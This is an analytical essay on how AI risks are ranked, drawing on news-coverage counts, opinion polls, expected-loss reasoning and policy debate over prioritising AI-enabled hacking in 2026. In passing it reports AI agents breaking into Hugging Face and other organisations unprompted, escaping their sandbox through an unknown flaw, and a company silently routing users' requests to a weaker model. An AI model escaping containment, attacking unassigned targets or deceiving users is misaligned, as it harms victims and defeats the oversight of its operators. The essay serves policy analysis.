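The leading worry about AI can depend on how it is measured. Suppose that on a street of ten people, nine worry a little that criminals will use AI to steal their savings, and six worry a lot about losing their jobs to it. Theft leads by the number of people worried, but if each person names one main worry, jobs lead by six to four. If the local newspaper has mostly printed stories about machines wiping out humanity, extinction leads in press coverage.

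### Counts of news stories

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, counted the harms that news outlets in six countries attributed to AI. They collected 31,252 English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used the language model GPT-4o to summarise the harms in each. The model found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles and sorted them into seven categories; an article could count towards several. Its sorting agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 300.

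The two largest categories were misuse and a broad group of social harms, such as inequality, economic and cultural effects, and environmental damage:

| Country | Articles on social, economic and environmental harm | Articles on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% |
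| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% |

Misuse came second in the United States and South Africa and first in the other four countries, though its lead in Britain is small enough to be due to chance. The misuse category combines cyberattacks with disinformation and targeted manipulation, so these rankings don't show where hacking alone would have placed. Right-leaning American outlets wrote about misuse in 43.1 percent of their articles, more than other American outlets did, but some of those articles were about the government using AI to "push a leftist agenda" rather than about hacking.

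About 20 percent of the American articles covered failures and limits of AI systems, a category that ranges from chatbots with weak safeguards to human extinction. Allaham and colleagues found that left-leaning outlets wrote more about weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about mass harm and loss of control.

The sample excludes most paywalled articles and counts a passing mention as much as a front-page investigation. It ends in October 2024, before Britain renamed its institute and well before Mythos Preview, so it cannot show whether journalists followed officials in shifting their focus to cybersecurity. The sample does show that misuse was already a major theme in the press before officials made that shift.

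### Extinction warnings return to the news

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, his warning that AI could end humanity had 142 million views on X within about 36 hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

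Politicians from both American parties responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had argued loudly for beating China in AI, described the risks as "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing the following week on AI's "extraordinary dangers". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

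By the middle of the month, company heads Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all joined calls for slower development of advanced AI, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Amodei's company had made a similar argument in August, after its models' break-ins. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the companies' leaders wanted to give regulation time to catch up, and that Trump objected because China might gain an advantage.

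More senior people had made Coxon's argument before him. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares his post with earlier ones. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and about a million people saw his warning in two days. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support ways of deliberately pacing development.

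Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the difference. One is that Americans had meanwhile become angry about the data centres that run AI. Opinion had been evenly split until February and March 2026, when a majority turned against them. By September, 77 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. People who already resented the industry might have been more willing to believe the worst about it.

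The other explanation is an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so more people repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no reason to believe him over Leike or Sharma, or to dismiss him.

Both explanations are plausible, but AI agents also broke into Hugging Face and other organisations between Sharma's post and Coxon's. Axios describes Washington as "already rattled" by the Hugging Face attack. A handful of posts is too few to separate these causes, and views also depend on which posts X shows people.

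Axios also reports that most of the public backlash against AI until then had been about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. Its list leaves out hacking, even though officials had called in the heads of the largest banks to discuss it five months earlier. The list is two journalists' impression, not a count, but it suggests that the alarm over Mythos was mostly confined to governments, companies and specialists.

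### How many people feared for human survival

Pollsters had been asking about extinction since 2023. That April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race". Forty-six percent chose one of the two strongest answers (19 percent the strongest and 27 percent the next strongest). When YouGov polled 1,989 adults in November, 43 percent chose one of those two answers.

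Concern may then have fallen. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults in which 36 percent were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. If the surveys are otherwise comparable, a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned about that outcome rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly moved, from 45 to 44 percent. Cruz's reaction shows, however, that the fear had not become a purely left-wing cause.

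Two large polls followed Coxon's post. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Sixty-three percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17 percent who thought this "almost certain", 20 percent who saw a significant risk and 26 percent who saw a moderate one. The partisan gap was smaller here. Seventy percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters.

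On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found in September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

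It would be easy to line these figures up and conclude that fear of extinction had risen from 36 to 73 percent in two years. But the pollsters asked different questions:

| Poll | People asked | What they were asked about | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concern that AI *will* end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, November 2023 | 1,989 adults | The same | 43% |
| Survey in MarketingProfs, late 2024 | 1,110 adults | The same | 36% |
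| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI *could* destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | National sample of adults | Concern that future AI *could potentially* threaten human survival | 73% |

People agree more readily that something "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will" end the human race, so part of the difference between 2023 and 2026 must come from the wording. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, since one person may be very concerned about a danger they put at 1 percent, while another may think extinction quite likely and have decided not to dwell on it.

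All the September polls also came within about three weeks of Coxon's post, so they cannot show how much of the fear will last. The rise among liberals is better evidence of a real change, because YouGov compared concern about the same outcome over time. But the comparison does not show when concern rose or whether the attacks by AI agents caused the rise.

A sizeable minority of the public doubted the motives behind the warnings. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction really believe it, while 26 percent thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful. The same suspicion had followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview.

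### Which worry people put first

When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52 percent chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity," 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm, and 12 percent had no opinion. The 73 percent in Quinnipiac's poll therefore doesn't show that loss of control had become the public's main fear about AI. People could worry about human survival and still think other people were the greater danger, and some may have expected other people to cause the extinction.

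Respondents ranked misuse ahead of loss of control, as officials had in the spring. The result does not show that the public shared the officials' concern with hacking, because misuse also includes fraud, weapons, deepfakes and government surveillance.

Jobs are often the top concern in polls that ask about them. CBS News (2026) surveyed about 2,060 American adults in mid-May 2026, only weeks after the alarm over Mythos, and found that 65 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 18 percent expected it to increase them. In the late-2024 survey, however, 72 percent were not worried that they would lose their own job or working hours to AI. Many seem to expect others to lose their jobs, so the worry may be less intense than the large totals suggest.

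Jobs are not the top concern in every poll. In an April 2026 Fox News poll that Balara (2026) describes, 63 percent of voters thought AI mostly hurts privacy, while 56 percent thought it mostly hurts American job creation. Privacy is closer to cybersecurity than jobs are, since hacking often exposes personal records, but voters may equally have been thinking of the data that companies and governments collect without hacking.

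Ortutay and Sanders describe a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same of protecting workers. Respondents rated each goal separately, so the poll doesn't show which they would put first. One respondent, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, put the loss of jobs first, including his own, and pictured self-driving trucks running day and night. He also mentioned *Terminator*, in which robots try to kill everybody.

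British surveys likewise suggest that everyday effects matter more to people than extinction does. *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that, in the week of the Bletchley summit in 2023, 18 percent of Britons told YouGov their first thought about AI was the risk to humanity's survival. Half thought first of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs. This comes close to measuring which concern leads, although people may not think first of what they fear most.

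Economic worry was still strong in Britain in 2026. The research firm Opinium surveyed the public from 16 to 22 April, just after Mythos Preview appeared, for King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Seven in ten were worried about AI's economic effects, six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created, and one in five expected civil unrest. The study was about work, so it cannot show how these worries compare with fear of hacking or extinction.

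#### Fear of extinction is not a political priority for most people

Even voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction may not treat it as a political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and did not put AI in their top two.

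A voter who cannot pay the rent this month may put the cost of living first without being indifferent to extinction, especially if no candidate seems able to prevent it, so "don't care" is an unfair summary. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argued that the danger remains theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. He compared it with abortion, where polls had not shown how much overturning *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. The poll came about a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but that attack did not affect most voters' lives either.

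#### Slowing down was more popular than stopping

The public's preferred remedy also depends on which options pollsters offer. Politico's pollster asked people to choose between pausing and continuing development, and 48 percent chose to pause while 31 percent chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Some of the people who chose a pause in the Politico poll might have chosen slowing down if it had been an option.

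The Quinnipiac University Poll also found that 86 percent of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Such standards could cover hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, so people could support them without agreeing on which danger was worst. The June order, by contrast, made testing voluntary and covered only hacking.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

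In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits.

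In these experiments, the headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

The complaint about cybersecurity is the opposite one, that stories about hacking draw attention away from extinction and loss of control. Hoes and Gilardi found that people can take on a new worry about AI without giving up an old one, which makes this a little less likely for individual readers. But they did not test the cybersecurity case, which may differ. People already felt strongly about immediate harms, so a few headlines might not have weakened that concern. Concern about extinction was weaker to begin with and might fade more easily. On the other hand, a story about an AI agent that breaks into a company by itself might increase both fears.

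The experiments also measured what readers felt shortly after seeing headlines. People can worry about hacking, jobs and extinction at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and Senate committees can hold only so many hearings. Hacking could therefore displace other risks from the news or from legislation without changing people's private fears. The September polls are consistent with this, because most Americans feared for human survival after a spring and summer in which the administration's new rules dealt almost entirely with hacking.

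## Whether cyber attacks deserve first place among AI risks

Someone who defends the administration's concentration on hacking in the spring and summer of 2026 need not think that fears for human survival are foolish. The defence rests on four premises:

1. Policy should follow demonstrated harm or capability.
2. Hacking has the strongest evidence of that kind.
3. Governments and companies can act on it now.
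4. Acting on it does not weaken protection against graver risks.

Officials have mostly relied on parts of this argument without stating it explicitly, as the Commerce Department did when it told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks".

"First place" could mean that cyber attacks are the worst danger or the one to work on soonest. The four premises support only the second reading. Brookings' 2025 *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* takes a similar position on urgent risks in general, advising policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on them but to make sure they understand the existential threat.

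### Should policy wait for evidence?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that precautionary limits need a stronger justification than limits on proven harms, because they harm the people they restrict to prevent something that may never come. They give the example of encryption software. The US government feared it would help criminals, so it imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and the executive later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

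Evidence accumulates unevenly across dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that acts only on existing evidence will neglect dangers that are hard to study. Testers can spot a model that insults an ethnic group much more easily than one that subtly associates the group with worse jobs. Companies also choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

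Some disasters also follow a long run of good results. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues cite that record as one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. Hacking ability is much easier to measure, because a model either solves a capture-the-flag exercise or does not, and testers can repeat the exercise thousands of times. Permanent loss of control could never build up a record of repeated cases, because it could happen only once.

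But the Challenger engineers did have warnings, so the example is partly about people ignoring evidence. If "demonstrated" includes warning signs, the agents that attacked outsiders in 2026 count as evidence about loss of control too. In November the safety commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that AI systems able to overthrow governments might arrive within a year, though they might not. If they do, a government that waits for a demonstration could have only months to respond.

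Casper and colleagues propose a compromise that distinguishes *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that although a lack of evidence can be a fair reason to delay a ban, it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. This position is more convincing than waiting for proof or treating every prediction as proof, but it leaves open what a government should do if only a ban would be adequate.

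### An example with invented numbers

Risk managers often rank dangers by expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, note that the international standard ISO 31000 recommends roughly this.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Over the next ten years, a country has an 80 percent chance of suffering AI-assisted cyber attacks that cost it $200 billion. A pandemic engineered with AI's help would cost $20 trillion, a hundred times as much, but nobody knows how likely it is.

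| Invented risk | Chance in ten years | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | 80% | $200 billion | $160 billion |
| Pandemic, lower guess | 0.5% | $20 trillion | $100 billion |
| Pandemic, higher guess | 1% | $20 trillion | $200 billion |

If the pandemic has a 1 percent chance of happening, it ranks above the cyber attacks even though it is eighty times less likely, but at 0.5 percent it ranks below them. The order changes at 0.8 percent, and the country could not determine from any test or historical record whether the pandemic's probability is above or below that.

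Extinction is even harder to rank. If the country values its survival at $1,000 trillion, extinction outranks the cyber attacks at a probability of about 1 in 6,000. If it also counts every future generation, the loss can be set arbitrarily high, and almost any probability is then enough to rank extinction above the cyber attacks.

Where to spend money depends on expected loss and on how well the remedies work, so the country has to guess at the remedies' effect as well as the likelihood of disaster. Suppose $1 billion would prevent a tenth of the cyber losses, worth $16 billion, but only a fiftieth of the pandemic risk, worth $4 billion on the higher guess. Cyber defence would then be the better purchase, even though the pandemic is the larger danger. Pandemic prevention would be the better purchase if the same money could cut that risk by more than 8 percent.

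AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the social effects of algorithms, objects to this way of reasoning. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, call it "false precision". They point out that a coin's probability comes from repeated tosses, whereas the probability of an unprecedented AI disaster comes from asking experts. They also suspect that the method favours dangers with short, simple chains of causes. Violations of human rights might erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against any existential threat, but few people try to estimate how likely that is. Finally, they hold that no benefit elsewhere, however large, can outweigh a right.

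These are good reasons to distrust the totals. But a government with a limited budget still has to guess, even if it refuses to multiply probability by harm. If it spends nothing on preventing a pandemic, it is acting as though a pandemic were very unlikely or preventive measures were useless.

Expert surveys do not settle whether cyber attacks deserve first place among AI risks. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over the next five years. They defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a very expensive cyber attack counts the same as a million deaths. On average, the experts gave a 21.0 percent chance of a catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and 21.5 percent from dangerous capabilities in AI systems. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, and Saeri and colleagues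 stress that the figures are beliefs, not measured frequencies.

A government can respond to AI risks without ranking them if it considers how fast each harm spreads and whether it can be undone. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes this approach. It recommends a quick response to frequent, fast-spreading harms, and monitoring and early adjustment for effects that build up slowly, such as those on employment. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set limits in advance and keep a way to shut the system down. Under this scheme, hacking would get the fastest response and loss of control the strictest checks before release.

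### Taking the risks one at a time

Kapoor and Narayanan have long doubted probability estimates for AI risks. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, quoted by Casper and colleagues, they call it "not meaningful" to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-level abilities) because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate.

Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is to identify specific risks and build defences against each. In September 2026, they wrote that cyberoffence had become urgent because agents can carry it out autonomously, and that biological risks and military AI needed similar investment. For biology, they suggest in the Knight essay that governments screen orders for synthetic DNA, track access to dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to get past the checks. These measures don't require an estimate of how likely a pandemic is, and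 they help even if the attacker never uses AI.

This answers part of the objection about rare disasters, because a government that has identified a danger can defend against it before anyone is harmed. It justifies placing hacking early on the list of AI risks, but not neglecting the others.

Safety researchers doubt that any list of specific defences can be complete. A capable agent working against its operators could look for a route nobody has thought to block, as OpenAI's agents did when they left their sandbox through an unknown flaw. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. The two sides have moved closer, since Kapoor and Narayanan now accept that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem, but they still disagree about whether defences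 against particular harms would be enough if control failed. A patch protects a server from rogue agents as well as criminals, but only against attacks through the flaw it repaired.

Writers on regulation also disagree about preparing for unfamiliar dangers. A reviewer for Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend recent work, summarises Narayanan and Kapoor as arguing that anything governments do now about superintelligence will turn out to be misdirected. The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, from 2025, argues instead that governance should centre on new threats rather than familiar ones. The concern about misdirected action applies most to detailed technical rules. A legal power to stop a model in an emergency would probably stay useful for longer.

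### Does hacking have the strongest evidence?

In terms of capability, cyber attacks probably deserve first place among AI risks. Testers have watched models take over whole simulated networks, spies and criminals have used models against real victims, and AI agents have broken into companies without being told to. No other serious AI risk has all three kinds of evidence.

Nobody has shown that AI has increased total losses from hacking. *Mythos Danger False Alarm*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, accepts that AI cyber risks are real but argues that officials overstated how much Mythos added to them, since much commercial software already has exploitable flaws. Civil-society critics can point to people whom the police wrongly arrested after an AI system misidentified them. If AI risks are ranked by harm already suffered, there is a good case for ranking discrimination above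 hacking.

Those critics have also faced demands for evidence. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, who said there had not been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination. This seemingly neutral demand can therefore work against both safety researchers and civil-society groups, while favouring risks that someone has already paid to measure.

Governments and AI companies have spent a great deal on measuring hacking. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that more developers now regularly publish details of cyber threats. An employer has no similar reason to publish how many applicants its software wrongly rejected. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a focus on the most powerful systems misses the harm that less powerful ones cause. It recommends comprehensive incident reporting to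 reveal such harm.

Ranking risks by what has been demonstrated can also understate biological risks. Bengio and colleagues also reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Failing to rule out a risk is weaker evidence than a working exploit, but the developers thought it was enough to act on.

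Experts don't clearly put hacking first either. When Saeri and colleagues asked them for their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came top with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. The leading category includes biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons, so some who chose it may have given little thought to hacking. But they answered before Mythos appeared, and some might choose differently now.

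### What governments and companies can do now

Security practitioners have the clearest plan for immediate action. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls on every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months, and on the US government to help find, rank and repair flaws.

The security specialist Rob T. Lee (2026) argues in *Secure What Is Already Here* that his field's task is to secure existing systems, not to predict whether humanity will exist in five years. But he wants people to investigate catastrophic scenarios as they would a break-in. For example, he asks who would pay for an AI botnet (a network of hijacked machines) that held the internet to ransom. The provider could cut it off if it ran on a commercial model, while somebody would have to buy chips and electricity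 if it ran on an open-weight one.

Lee's question turns a vague fear into steps that people can check, which should be useful to safety researchers as well. It doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's own computers and had no bill to pay. Lee also doubts that people believe in a 10 percent chance of extinction, because none of them is cashing in a pension. This test is weaker, because someone who believes in that chance still has a 90 percent chance of needing the pension.

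The practical objections are mostly to restricting models, not to repairing software. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open-weight models have closed the gap with the frontier. He reads a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that they no longer think governments can keep these abilities from attackers. He overstates how far the gap has closed, since AISI and CAISI found a month later that Kimi K3 was well behind at building exploits, but a lead of several months would still only delay attackers' access to these abilities.

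Restrictions can also hinder defenders. CEPA's *Cybersecurity Let’s Not Tie Defenders’ Hands* reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, safeguards on Western commercial models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a victim examining an attack from a criminal planning one. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines.

A delay is still valuable if people use it to repair software, so these objections count more against long-term restrictions than brief ones. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point in the Knight essay, where they argue for *resilience*, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They later called it the most neglected part of a broad set of defences in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani.

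Feasible defences alone do not put hacking ahead of other risks, because screening DNA orders is feasible too. Work on biological defences may even need to start earlier because, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out, they take longer to build. Suppose two threats will both become serious in three years, and that software repairs take six months while a stockpile takes three years. A government with one spare team should start on the stockpile first. In reality hacking is already under way, so repairs cannot wait, but their speed is not a reason to postpone the stockpile.

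### What a focus on hacking may leave out

Mailyn Fidler and Matt Kristoffersen warn that people can invoke "cybersecurity" instead of reasoning through hard policy choices. Somebody has to decide who may hold back a model, on what evidence, and who can challenge the decision. In the case of the June order, once officials had described the problem as cybersecurity, it seemed natural to let the NSA decide which models count and to keep the threshold secret. Those choices may be defensible, but they need a justification beyond the cybersecurity label.

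Leicht's *Locked Down* also describes control over AI policy moving from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies. He and Phillips-Robins warn of "governance by streetlight", in which the administration deals with what it happens to notice and leaves alone what developers conceal. In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* argued that self-serving hype was steering regulators toward the wrong fixes.

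The Stimson Center worries about who gains from restricted access. A few companies and agencies decide who may use the strongest models, and the government can use reviews and export controls to punish a company it dislikes. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it sent requests it suspected of being for distillation (training a smaller model on a stronger one's answers) to a weaker model without telling users. Researchers objected, and within days Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. Distillation is largely a commercial threat to Anthropic, so safeguards that people accept for security can also protect a company's business.

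The Stimson Center adds that efforts to keep models from bad actors may divert money and attention from repairing software, in which case a focus on hacking could weaken protection against it. The evidence so far is mixed. Restricted access to Mythos Preview helped Glasswing's members find and fix more flaws, but the administration also proposed deep cuts to CISA. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind.

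Civil-society critics fear that governments will ignore bias, labour and accountability altogether if they put cyber attacks first. For example, a government that looks for AI risk only by testing frontier models for hacking ability would not examine a simple program that screens job applications and rejects most people over 50.

Loi and colleagues criticise talk of superintelligence, and only part of their criticism applies to cybersecurity. They complain that companies prefer risks that suggest technical solutions and require no change to their business models. Hacking partly fits that description, since AI companies sell the tools for defence. But hacking already has victims, so it isn't one of the "imagined catastrophes" they object to. They also take long-term risks seriously, and ask for assessments of AI's effects on fundamental rights and for the people it affects to have a say.

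One reply, which Kyle gave about bias, is that other bodies can deal with it. This is fair only where such a body exists and has the power and staff to do so.

### Measures that protect against several risks

The best argument for starting with cybersecurity is that many of its measures also work against other dangers. Saeri and colleagues point out that the same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard on the model can reduce several risks. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect many pre-release checks designed for hacking to help with biological risks as well.

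Cyber risk overlaps even more closely with loss of control. The *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, notes that people worried about superintelligence may see autonomous cyber attacks beyond human control as a serious near-term danger. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concentrates on where and how people deploy an AI system, because researchers still understand too little about its capabilities and tendencies, and a security engineer would recognise much of that work as containment.

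Safety and security specialists have also agreed on what to do next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for harder hacking tests, monitoring of groups of agents, shared reports of serious cyber incidents, and tests of what open-weight models can do after someone retrains them to cause harm. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) drew on interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society, and its agenda includes both ordinary cybersecurity and the governance of agents. Its contributors came from both Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI that may be working against its operators.

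How far a measure helps depends on the danger. The judgements in this table are inferences from how each measure works:

| Measure | Hacking by people | Biological misuse | Loss of control | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster software repairs | Yes | No | Partly, by closing escape routes | No |
| Tests before release | Yes | Only if they cover biology | Only if they cover behaviour as well as ability | Only if they cover bias |
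| Containing and monitoring agents | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if reports cover it |

Most of the benefits therefore depend on how governments and companies design the measure. A hacking test that records only whether a model broke in doesn't show whether the model might also attack a target nobody assigned. The same test could show both if testers also recorded which systems the model tried to reach, which would take much less work than building a second test.

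Incident reporting has the widest reach, but few countries have it. Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that only the European Union had enacted a requirement for frontier developers to report serious incidents. The World Internet Conference looked at 24 countries in August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A law that made companies report only break-ins would help with hacking and some cases of losing control of AI systems, but it would miss a hiring program that rejects applicants over 50. To cover that program, the law would need a broader definition of an incident and would have to apply to employers as well as frontier developers.
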